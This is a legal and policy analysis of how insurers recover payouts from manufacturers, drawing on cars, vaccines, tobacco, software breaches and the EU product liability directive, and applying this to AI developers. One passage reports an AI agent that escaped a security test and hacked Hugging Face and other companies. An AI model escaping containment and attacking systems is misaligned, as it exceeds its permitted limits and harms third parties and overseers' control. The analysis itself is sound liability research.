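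In 2018 a study group at Japan's transport ministry considered how to treat self-driving cars, short of those that can drive anywhere without a human. It compared three ways to make carmakers contribute:

- keep the owner liable and make it easier for insurers to recover from carmakers
- keep the owner liable and have carmakers pay part of the cost of insurance in advance
- make carmakers liable without fault for accidents that a defective driving system causes

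The group chose the first. It thought insurers would need recording devices in cars, cooperation from carmakers and a way to investigate the causes of accidents, which is similar to the British list.

An insurer that sues a Japanese carmaker still has to prove a defect or negligence, so the difficult part of the claim is much the same in both countries. The rejected option of advance payments would have avoided that problem, since carmakers would have contributed even if no one could prove a defect. But unless the payments depended on each company's accident record, the scheme would have given carmakers no incentive to make their systems safer. There seems to be no public figure for how much Japanese insurers have recovered from the makers of automated cars.

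### The American vaccine fund's right to sue

The vaccine programme that Congress created in 1986 has a much longer record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works. An injured person files a petition against the US health secretary. A special master, an officer who acts much like a judge, decides the petition, and a trust fund pays any award.

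The petitioner does not have to prove fault. An official table lists injuries known to follow each vaccine and how soon they appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the petitioner must show causation with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes this process as much easier than an ordinary lawsuit, in which the petitioner would also have to prove the manufacturer's fault.

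Payment is not especially quick, though. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but a 2014 government audit found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or about three and a half excluding thousands of autism claims. At most eight special masters handle the petitions, and they had more than 3,400 pending in September 2025.

Under the United States Code's *Subrogation* (2010), once the fund pays a petitioner, it takes over "all rights of the petitioner" relating to the injury and can recover up to the amount it paid. The original 1986 law also let a court send the record of a case to the health secretary and the attorney general and recommend that they investigate or sue. Congress removed that provision in 1987, before the programme started.

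The fund's remaining right to recover from manufacturers is weak because the same law protects them. The law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* that it also bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective, even if a safer design existed (Congressional Research Service, *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*). The fund has only the petitioner's rights, so it presumably faces the same bar. It could still bring a claim over a contaminated batch, for example, but most of the injuries it pays for are side effects of properly made vaccines.

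The fund also tends to miss the claims with the best chance against a manufacturer. A petitioner can withdraw if there is no decision after 240 days, or reject the judgment, and sue the manufacturer instead. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its Gardasil vaccine, most after going through the programme first, and one lawyer withdrew about 320 petitions to bring such suits. These petitioners take nothing from the fund, so the fund has no claim to take over. (They may not have strong cases either. The chief special master thought many of the claims highly unlikely to succeed in the programme.)

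To recover money from a manufacturer, the government would also have to argue in court that the vaccine caused the injury. That would be awkward, because Justice Department lawyers represent the health secretary against petitioners, and in many settlements the secretary pays without conceding causation. Any insurer that pays quickly on a presumption has a milder version of this problem, because it may have little evidence of causation when it seeks recovery from the manufacturer.

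### Whether the fund has ever recovered anything

There seems to be no public record of the fund recovering money from a manufacturer. The Treasury's accounts, *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), show income of $403.1 million in the 2024 fiscal year: $241.8 million from a tax on vaccines, $154.9 million from interest and $6.4 million that agencies returned. The accounts have no entry for recoveries from manufacturers, but they cover only that year and cannot rule out a recovery in another.

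OpenOMB's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund*, a federal budget paper, seems to suggest otherwise. It lists $2.2 million in recoveries of earlier payments and cites the subrogation section next to the figure, but it doesn't give the source of the money. The $2.2 million and two related lines add up to exactly $20 million, and another line deducts the same amount. That looks more like bookkeeping for returned funds than the proceeds of lawsuits. Even if manufacturers had paid all $2.2 million, that would be less than 1% of the programme's $271.6 million budget.

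### A tax in place of recovery claims

Manufacturers pay into the fund through an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine protects against. A combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore taxed $2.25 per dose. In fiscal 2024 the tax brought in about 97% of what the fund paid out, net of refunds.

By that measure the vaccine industry covers nearly the whole cost of the programme. But Relias Media's *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* reports that manufacturers passed the tax on to buyers, including state governments. A manufacturer also cannot lower its tax by making a safer vaccine.

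For example, suppose a company sells 10 million doses a year of a vaccine against one disease and pays $7.5 million in tax. *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* reports just over 10,000 compensated claims for over 5 billion doses between 2006 and 2023, or about two per million. At that rate, the company's vaccine would lead to 20 compensated claims a year, which would cost the fund $8 million at $400,000 each. A new design that halved the injuries would save the fund $4 million a year, but the company would still pay $7.5 million in tax. With recovery claims at the 7.2% pass-through rate assumed earlier, the new design would also save the company a modest $288,000 a year.

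The tax used to vary by vaccine. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, explain that the government first set each rate to match the expected cost of liability:

| Vaccine | Original tax per dose | Share of 1988 price |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | $4.56 | 41% |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | 19% |
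| Oral polio | $0.29 | 3% |
| Diphtheria and tetanus only | $0.06 | 8% |

These rates made prices reflect risk, which could steer buyers toward safer products, as Hanson and Logue's ten-cent charge on a can of tuna would. But they gave manufacturers little financial reason to improve a vaccine. According to Relias Media, the $4.56 rate applied to any combination that included whooping cough, so a company that switched to the version with fewer side effects would have paid the same tax. In the late 1990s Congress replaced the separate rates with the flat 75 cents, which removed most of the tax's connection to risk.

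### Prices and safety after the vaccine programme began

In 1988, the compensation programme removed most lawsuits over vaccines. If those lawsuits had been keeping vaccines safe, safety might have declined afterwards. Philipson and colleagues looked for changes in both prices and safety.

The evidence that lawsuits affected vaccine prices is fairly convincing. Before lawsuits became common, the vaccine with the whooping cough component cost about the same as the one without it. At the peak in 1986, it cost $14.58 more, in 2008 dollars. After the programme began, its price before tax fell by 34%, while the measles vaccine's fell by 31% and the mumps vaccine's by 22%. The prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits rose or stayed the same.

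The safety evidence is much weaker. Five vaccines from before the programme averaged 15.4 adverse event reports per 100,000 children in the recommended age group, and eight later ones averaged 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant, and the vaccines were for different diseases, with some naturally causing more reactions than others. Nobody checks whether the vaccine caused a reported event, and many events go unreported. With 13 vaccines and such limited data, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline in safety.

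Philipson and colleagues think vaccine safety did not decline because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required more than liability did, including clinical trials before sale. This explanation fits Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability and seems plausible for vaccines. It would apply to AI only where a regulator set safety standards as demanding as the FDA's and checked that they were met before release.

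The programme seems better than the old system at getting money to victims. The average payment was about $420,000 in 2008 dollars between 1980 and 1985, and about $1 million under the programme, though the mix of injuries may have changed. By 2009, the fund had paid petitioners' lawyers about 6 cents per dollar of compensation. The paper cites an estimate that the old system cost manufacturers $7 to $22 in legal and administrative expenses for every dollar that reached a patient. That range seems very high, and the 6 cents excludes the cost of running the programme, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

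### Medicine funds in Sweden and Japan

Other countries also pay for injuries from medicines without proof of fault. *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries* surveyed 23 schemes and found that 15 let people sue as well if they could prove fault. In six places, including Sweden, people could claim only through the scheme.

Governments fund most of these schemes, but Sweden's and Finland's rely on pharmaceutical insurance, according to *The Model of “Informed Refusal” for Vaccination*. Sweden's policy covers injuries from medicines generally, and drug companies contribute in proportion to their sales. A company whose drugs injure many patients pays no more than a company with the same sales and a clean record, so the scheme has the same weakness as the vaccine tax.

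Japan's fund for adverse drug reactions, which began in 1980, partly avoids this. Every manufacturer pays a contribution based on its sales. If the fund compensated patients for reactions to a company's drug in the previous year, that company also pays a surcharge of a quarter of the cost. The fund only has to identify the drug that caused the injury, and does not need to show that the drug was defective. (When somebody is clearly liable for an injury, the fund generally does not pay, and the patient has to claim from whoever is responsible.)

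The surcharge amounts to a 25% pass-through rate without a lawsuit. If it applied to the vaccine company in the earlier example, reducing injury costs by $4 million a year would save the company $1 million a year. The surcharge resembles Rosenberg and Adediran's plan to charge device makers on proof of causation alone, although they wanted the manufacturer to pay the whole cost. No study seems to have tested whether the surcharge has made Japanese medicines safer.

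Under a similar charge on AI developers, someone would still have to decide which model caused a loss. This is usually harder than identifying a drug from its packet and the patient's medical records.

### Why the recovery rights go unused

| Scheme | Who pays first | What the payer must prove to recover | Known recoveries from manufacturers | Evidence of an effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
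| Britain, self-driving cars | The car's insurer | A defect or negligence | None | None yet |
| Japan, self-driving cars | The owner's insurer | A defect or negligence | No figure | None yet |
| US, vaccines | A fund that a tax on doses pays for | Fault of a kind the vaccine law still allows, such as bad manufacturing | None | No decline found, on weak data |
| Sweden, medicines | Drug companies' joint insurance | Contributions follow sales | No figure | No study found |
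| Japan, medicines | A fund that manufacturers pay into | Only that the drug caused the injury | A surcharge of a quarter of the cost | No study found |

Britain's recovery right has no track record because it is new. Insurers cannot recover for crashes that have not happened, so the lack of claims is not evidence that the right will fail, as it would be if authorised cars had been common for five years.

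The vaccine fund has had the right to recover from manufacturers since 1988, and its awards are large enough to justify suing. They averaged nearly $1 million through 2009, so if a suit cost $300,000, a chance of winning of about 30% would make it worthwhile. Recovery is difficult because the law protects manufacturers from most of the claims the fund could bring, and many awards rest on a presumption that would not hold up in an ordinary court.

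None of these schemes has clearly failed because its claims were too small, but the British one could. Suppose a self-driving car causes £3,000 of damage to a parked van, and an expert would charge £60,000 to analyse the software. Even an insurer certain to win would need more than 20 such claims from the same fault to recover more than the expert's fee. If small sums were the obstacle, insurers would still sue over serious injuries but not minor damage, whereas difficulty of proof would deter them from suing over either.

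The size of insurers' recovery claims could therefore show which problem matters more. Section 7 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* provides for a ministerial report on how the scheme operates. If that report gave the number and size of recovery claims and named the defendants, it would provide a public figure for how much insurers recover from manufacturers, which American insurance records lack.

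## Lawsuits by insurers against manufacturers and software suppliers

Insurers can sue manufacturers under ordinary law. *Insurer chases $302K from Amazon over coffee maker fire* (Romero, 2026) describes a typical claim, in which a Wisconsin insurer wants $301,936 from Amazon because the thermostat in an Amazon Basics coffee maker allegedly failed and set fire to a house.

The insurer's claim is stronger because the fire damaged a house. Under the economic loss rule, people generally cannot sue in tort for a purely financial loss, or for damage that a defective product does only to itself. If the coffee maker had just stopped working, the owner would have had to rely on a warranty or the contract of sale. Many AI losses are closer to that case. The surveying firm's deleted records fall in between, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

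Insurers never bring most of the recovery claims they could, and they settle most of the rest, usually in private. The cases that reach the news or an appeal court tend to be unusually large or to raise an unsettled point of law, so insurers' win rate in those cases is weak evidence of their chances in general.

### Hyundai and Kia

Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and Kia made 14.3 million cars for the US market without an engine immobiliser, a device that stops a car from starting without the right key. In 2020 a way to start these cars with a screwdriver and a USB cable spread on social media, and thefts surged. Insurers paid for the stolen and damaged cars, then sued to recover more than $1 billion. *Insurers Appeal Dismissal of South Korean Defendants from Hyundai/Kia Theft MDL* (HarrisMartin, 2024) counts more than 400 insurers, while *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B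 Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) counts roughly 200.

The insurers rely on consumer protection law, warranty, negligence and fraud. In November 2023 a federal judge in California let these claims proceed against the carmakers' American subsidiaries, as Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can’t Escape Insurers’ Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars* (2023) explains. An AI developer would probably raise some of the same objections as the carmakers. The carmakers argued that the insurers had collected premiums to cover theft and should not recover what they paid out. The judge answered that the fault lay almost entirely with the companies that had left out an anti-theft device. The carmakers also wanted specific facts about each policyholder, but the judge did not require them. The economic loss rule did not help the carmakers, because a missing anti-theft device can lead to injuries and damage to other property,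 for instance when a thief crashes the car.

The ruling is also relevant to the misuse of AI, because the losses were directly caused by thieves who stole cars without immobilisers, much as a hacker might use a model to harm someone. The judge still found the insurers' arguments that the thefts were foreseeable strong enough for the lawsuits to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023).

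The South Korean parent companies, which made the cars, won dismissal from the case in 2024 by arguing that American courts had no jurisdiction over them. In September 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision. Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* that more than 70% of each company's US-bound shipments had gone through California ports, and that the companies had fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada. The court sent one part of the jurisdiction question back to the trial judge, so nearly three years after their first win, the insurers are still arguing about whether they can sue the parent companies. Insurers suing an AI developer based in China would face a similar argument.

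One insurer's claim has gone to trial. Law360's case page, *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft Litigation*, describes State Auto's suit against Hyundai's American subsidiary as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what the other claims are worth. A calendar from the US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) lists May 13 as the second day of a jury trial. Public reports do not make clear how the trial ended.

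A billion dollars comes to only about $70 a car. If the insurers recovered 31.4 cents of each dollar they pursued, as health insurers did in product liability files, the carmakers would pay about $22 a car. A carmaker deciding in 2011 whether to fit an immobiliser would have discounted even that amount, because it could not know that a theft craze would happen.

### Health insurers and the tobacco companies

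In the 1990s American health insurers and union health funds tried to make tobacco companies pay for treating smokers. Subrogation would have required them to identify each smoker, prove that cigarettes had caused the illness, and face every defence the companies could use against the smoker. Those defences had worked so well that no smoker had won a lasting recovery before the 1990s, according to Dagan and White's *Governments, Citizens, and Injurious Industries* (2000).

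Many payers therefore sued for their own losses, arguing that the companies had deceived the public and so driven up the cost of health care. Courts mostly held that these losses were too remote to recover. This rule dates back to at least 1856, when a Connecticut court decided that a life insurer could not sue a railway for negligently killing a policyholder, because the insurer lost money only through its contract with him.

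The federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to union health funds in 1999, in *Laborers Local 17 v. Philip Morris*. The funds had lost money only because smokers fell ill. To set damages, a court would have to guess how many smokers would have quit if the tobacco companies had been honest, and make sure the companies did not pay both the fund and the smoker for the same illness. The smokers could also sue for themselves.

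Some payers tried subrogation without naming their patients, and New York courts dismissed those claims because the companies could not defend themselves against unidentified people. A payer could bring thousands of individual cases, which cost too much, or one large case, which courts would probably reject. One exception was Blue Cross in Minnesota, which sued alongside the state under consumer protection and antitrust laws that the state's supreme court read broadly. It settled for $469 million in 1998.

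State governments did far better than private payers. They sued to recover their Medicaid spending on smokers, and in 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. Dagan and White argue that subrogation was the states' only valid claim, that the states had not presented it adequately, and that courts had rightly rejected most of the states' other theories. Their argument assumes that the companies were liable to smokers, which Dagan accepts and White doubts. If Dagan and White are right, the size of the settlement had little to do with the strength of the states' legal case.

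Dagan and White also argue that the states gave the companies benefits in return, including protection from competitors, partly at the expense of future customers and injured smokers. A payer that settles its own claim may care little about other victims. An insurer might accept money from an AI developer to keep quiet about a flaw that is still harming people.

The payments also depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so they work much like the vaccine tax. The payments raised prices, which discourages smoking, but a company does not pay less for making a less harmful cigarette.

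A legislature can remove both obstacles that private payers faced. British Columbia passed a law that lets the province sue tobacco companies directly for the cost of treating smokers and prove its case with population statistics. Other provinces passed similar laws, and in 2025 a Canadian court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, most of it for the provinces.

### Payers that bought the drug

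Payers have had more success against drug companies when they sued to recover what they had spent on the drug. Kaiser, a large American health plan, paid for prescriptions of the epilepsy drug Neurontin to treat other conditions, for which the drug had little proven benefit. It sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, under federal racketeering law for fraudulent marketing. A jury awarded $47 million, which the law tripled to $142 million, and the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the award in 2013.

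The court did not think Kaiser's loss was too remote, because the marketing was meant to make health plans pay for more prescriptions. It also accepted statistical evidence of the marketing's effect on doctors. The appeals court in New York has been more sceptical of such claims, partly because each doctor decides independently what to prescribe.

Kaiser recovered what it had spent on pills, not the cost of treating injuries. The closest AI equivalent would be a health plan recovering what it paid for a diagnostic tool that did not work as advertised. A health insurer whose member followed a free chatbot's bad advice has not bought anything from the developer, so it would need to bring the member's own claim or persuade a court that its loss was not too remote from the developer's conduct.

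### Blackbaud and the value of a shared contract

Software cases are more like AI cases, because they mostly involve financial losses and depend heavily on contracts. Blackbaud hosts donor records for charities and schools. In 2020 a hacker spent months in its systems, copied donors' data and demanded a ransom. Blackbaud sent its clients a "toolkit" for investigating the breach themselves. The clients hired forensic firms and lawyers, notified donors and paid for credit monitoring, and their cyber insurers covered much of the cost.

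The insurers then sued Blackbaud. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (Seitz, 2026), Travelers had paid about $1.56 million and three other insurers more than $600,000, for a total of 97 clients. Travelers insured 78 of them, according to the Delaware Superior Court, so it paid an average of about $20,000 per client, and hardly any of these claims would have been worth a separate lawsuit.

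The lower court dismissed the combined claims twice. It wanted the insurers to specify what data each client had lost, which privacy laws applied and what the client had spent. In February 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Seitz reasoned that the insurers had named every client, all the clients had signed the same contract, and their costs were similar. The tobacco payers, by contrast, had sued over an undefined group of patients with different illnesses.

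This kind of pooling could make small AI claims worth pursuing, and AI developers also sell on standard terms. Law360's *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance* makes much the same point about the economics of cyber claims.

More than five years after the breach, though, the insurers have won only the right to continue their suit. They did not appeal the lower court's dismissal of their negligence claims, so only the claim for breach of contract remains. Seitz allows Blackbaud to argue later that the contract caps the damages.

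Allied World, another insurer, has brought a similar claim against Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. A ransomware attack in February 2024 shut down Change Healthcare's services, and Allied World reimbursed Avesis, a dental insurer, for the cost of replacing them. Paubox's *Insurer sues Change Healthcare for $1M after paying out ransomware losses* reports that Allied World sued for breach of contract in May 2026 and that no court had yet ruled. The attackers allegedly got in through a support employee's account that needed only a password. Allied World is seeking a little over $1 million, which would add only about 0.04% to the more than $2.3 billion the attack has already cost Change Healthcare's owner.

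### One step further up the chain

Travelers and Allied World are each suing in place of a customer of the defendant. In *Axis v. Barracuda*, which the federal appeals court in Boston decided in November 2025, the defendant was one company further removed.

Zoll, a medical company, hired Fusion to provide its email, and Fusion used archiving technology from Barracuda. A breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's customers. They sued Zoll, which settled. Fusion's insurer, Axis, then acquired both Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda. If the email service had been an AI product, Zoll would have been the deployer, Fusion the product builder and Barracuda the model developer.

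Axis lost on every claim. Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, which was at best its "independent contractor's independent contractor", and the court would not make so distant a supplier reimburse Zoll's settlement. Fusion had a contract with Barracuda, but Fusion had not met one of its conditions, which was to include a term limiting Barracuda's liability to third parties. Axis also argued that Barracuda had breached its duty of good faith to Fusion, but could not identify a contractual right to support that claim. Two lawyers writing in Claims Journal conclude that where courts follow this decision, an insurer will probably be able to recover only if its policyholder had a contract with the defendant.

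That may be too broad. Zoll's claim was for equitable indemnification, a narrow remedy that shifts a debt to whoever ought to bear it. Someone physically injured by a product can usually sue the manufacturer even without a contract. The case is still discouraging for claims over financial losses. An AI developer could put a condition like Barracuda's in its terms, and a small product builder could easily overlook it.

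### CrowdStrike

In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No insurer seems to have publicly sued CrowdStrike to recover what it paid in claims, although this looked like an ideal subrogation case because one supplier's mistake hurt thousands of customers on the same day.

One reason is that insurers did not pay much. An analyst said in Claims Journal's *Insurers Face Business Interruption Claims After Global Tech Outage* (2024) that a typical business interruption policy in a commercial insurance programme would not have covered the outage. Parametrix, which insures cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. In Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, industry sources described the financial impact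 on cyber insurers as negligible.

An insurer has nothing to recover until it has paid a claim, and some insurers are still disputing whether they owe anything. Mealey's reports in *Insurer, Airline File Dueling Coverage Complaints Over CrowdStrike Outage* (2026) that an airline and its excess insurer were suing each other in July 2026 over coverage for the outage, which the airline says forced it to cancel more than 1,600 flights.

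The liability caps in CrowdStrike's contracts are another obstacle. When Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued anyway, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue claims that included gross negligence, which liability caps often do not cover. An insurer with a $2 million claim would have less reason to try such a difficult argument.

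### What led the defendants to change

Most of these defendants did change their products or practices, but the changes generally came before the insurers had won anything.

Hyundai and Kia began offering free anti-theft software in early 2023, and Hyundai had installed it on more than a million cars by that November. The software then became part of a settlement with car owners. The carmakers' law firm, Quinn Emanuel, values that settlement at more than $275 million (*Unanimous Ninth Circuit Win in “Kia Boyz” Class Action*, 2026). In December 2025 the carmakers settled with 35 states, agreeing to put immobilisers in all future US cars and to offer free repairs for existing ones, which could cost over $500 million (Dura, *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*, 2025). California's part of the deal also includes compensation for some owners whose cars thieves had damaged (California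 Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*).

| Defendant | Change | Main source of pressure | Insurers' claims at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia | Free anti-theft software, 2023 | Thefts, bad publicity, car owners' lawsuits | No ruling yet |
| Hyundai and Kia | Immobilisers in all future US cars, 2025 | 35 states | Awaiting trial |
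| Tobacco companies | Limits on advertising, 1998 | State lawsuits | Mostly failing, apart from Blue Cross in Minnesota |
| Pfizer | Guilty plea by the subsidiary that marketed Neurontin, 2004 | Federal prosecutors | Six years before Kaiser's verdict |
| Blackbaud | Stronger security and deletion of old data, 2023–24 | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | No ruling in insurers' favour |
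| CrowdStrike | Updates released in stages, 2024 | The outage and angry customers | None known |

Insurers may have had some influence despite the order of events. A carmaker that faces a $1 billion claim may be more willing to settle with regulators, and the insurers' suits may affect how it designs its next car. But an insurer has to pay its policyholder before it can sue, so it tends to act after everyone else. A court will also usually award the insurer only money, whereas a regulator can insist that the carmaker install an immobiliser.

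A defendant may also have to pay regulators more than insurers try to recover from it. Blackbaud paid $3 million to the federal securities regulator and $49 million to the states, a total of over 20 times what the insurers in the Delaware case had paid out.

Insurers may have had more effect on Hyundai and Kia by refusing to sell cover than by suing them. In early 2023 State Farm and Progressive stopped writing new policies for some models in some cities, which gave buyers an immediate reason to choose another car. Hanson and Logue had argued that first-party insurers generally ignore which products people use, but thought car insurance might be the exception.

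### Claims against AI developers

No insurer seems to have publicly brought a subrogation claim against the developer of an AI model. Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks compensation for the insurer's own loss, so it is not a subrogation claim. Its American subsidiary alleged in March 2026 that ChatGPT had helped a former disability claimant try to reopen a settled case, and that responding to the court filings had been expensive. It asked for about $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI could object that this loss is too remote because it resulted from another person's decision to go back to court.

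The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would make a better test. In July 2026 it emerged that an agent running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face. In November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over such attacks, according to Novak Jones (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models’ Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*. The state alleges that OpenAI violated consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with rights the public shares. California's attorney general says there were 80 known incidents.

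It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the other companies had insurance that covered the attacks, or whether any insurer has paid. An insurer that had paid would avoid several of the usual problems with recovery claims. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so there is no product builder between it and the companies attacked. Hugging Face was a bystander in the test, so OpenAI's terms of service may not apply. OpenAI has also publicly acknowledged the incident, which should make causation easier to prove, and California's case may bring out documents that would be too expensive for an insurer to obtain on its own.

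The economic loss rule would still be a problem, because the cost of investigating a break-in is a purely financial loss unless a court treats the affected systems as damaged property. A federal anti-hacking law lets victims sue over losses of $5,000 or more, but it requires intentional access. OpenAI would presumably argue that nobody at the company intended the attack, and courts have little experience deciding what an AI agent intends.

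After the incident, OpenAI said it was reinforcing its safeguards, and in September it published a new framework for disclosing such events. It did both before California sued and before any known claim from an insurer.

People who say ChatGPT contributed to physical harm are also suing OpenAI, and more than 30 of the cases concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The economic loss rule does not bar claims for physical injury, and whoever paid for the medical care may have a right to part of any damages. In British Columbia, the provincial government pays for most medical care and has a statutory right to recover the cost of treating injured people from whoever wrongfully injured them. A public health system could therefore be the first payer to recover money from an AI developer, through lawsuits that the victims started.

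## Whether the law and the contracts let a claim reach a model developer

An insurer that pays for a physical injury has a much better claim against a model developer than one that pays for lost business records. New European rules on defective products make this distinction sharply, and American tort law makes a similar one. Developers' contracts also limit what their business customers can recover.

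### Software as a product in Europe

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) treats software as a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm their defective products cause. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

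The directive covers software whether it runs on a customer's own device or the customer uses it over the internet, as most people use frontier models. It also classes providers of AI systems as manufacturers. When a builder puts a developer's model into its own chatbot, the model would probably count as a component. If a faulty component makes the finished product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the builder or the developer.

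An insurer can also bring the claim, because the directive expressly allows claims by anyone subrogated to the injured person's rights. Suppose an AI medication app tells a patient to double a dose, and a health insurer pays €80,000 for the resulting treatment. The insurer could claim the €80,000 from the model developer without suing the app's builder. If it sued the builder instead, the builder could seek to recover the money from the developer under national law.

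The developer would have some good defences. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product, for example because the builder gave the model the wrong dosage table. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a strong defence for models whose failures surprise the people who trained them. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. It isn't obvious how courts will reconcile that with the defence.

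The directive also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The insurer would reply that, unlike a book, the software generated the advice for a particular patient. Courts have not yet decided this question, and many chatbot claims may depend on it.

Other provisions favour the insurer. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after they sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software they still control. A developer that runs and updates its model on its own servers therefore cannot use this defence. If a hacker exploits a weakness in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the insurer can also sue its importer or authorised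 representative inside the EU, which might avoid the kind of jurisdiction fight insurers have had with Hyundai and Kia's parent companies.

Claims against developers of open models are harder to bring because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A builder that puts such a model into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the people who released the model are not, so the builder bears the cost.

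### Business losses

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. If the surveying firm that lost $400,000 of client records were in the EU, it would have no claim under the directive for its insurer to take over. A self-employed surveyor would have no claim for lost client records either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so a laptop that its owner also uses privately counts. Files used for both work and private life do not count, and the stated reason for this stricter rule is to avoid too many lawsuits. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination also do not qualify by themselves.

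| Loss involving AI | Who might pay first | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury after bad medical advice | Health insurer | Yes, if the advice counts as part of a defective product |
| House fire that a faulty AI heating controller starts | Home insurer | Yes |
| An agent deletes family photos | Probably nobody | Yes, unless a free backup exists |
| An agent deletes a firm's client records | The firm's insurer | No |
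| A robot wrecks machinery in a factory | The factory's insurer | No |
| Savings lost on a chatbot's advice | Probably nobody | No |

So the directive mainly helps health, home and other personal insurers. The business insurers in the fourth and fifth rows have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, including for businesses, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. Politicians are now arguing about whether to bring the proposal back, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's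 centrist groups disagree.

### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

The directive's rules on evidence might help insurers as much as strict liability does. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by letting only a few people see a document, and can require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form that others can understand. These rules are a significant change in countries where courts have rarely ordered much disclosure, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith's survey of how member states are adopting the directive.

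The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, usually because of technical complexity, and shows that one is likely.

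The last one seems written with AI in mind. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult. The court can presume causation on the same basis. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The presumption could change whether an insurer sues. If proving a defect in the medication app cost €50,000 and succeeded 40% of the time, the insurer could expect to recover €32,000 of its €80,000. That is less than the cost of proof, so it would not sue. If the presumption cut the cost to €20,000 and raised the chance of success to 50%, the insurer could expect to recover €40,000 and would sue.

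A product that lacks the logging the law requires also counts as breaking a safety rule. But the logging duties in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, apply to high-risk systems, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. A missing log is therefore unlikely to help many insurers before 2028.

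These rules may also lead insurers to sue the wrong company for safety purposes. They help a person claiming compensation for damage, and presumably an insurer in that person's place. But the directive leaves recourse between companies to national law, so a builder that has paid an insurer may have to prove the model's fault without any presumption. An insurer that only wants its money would sue whichever company is easier to beat, which will often be the builder, and the developer might then pay nothing.

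### Late and uneven national laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps, but the firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria published a draft in October but had no government bill by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

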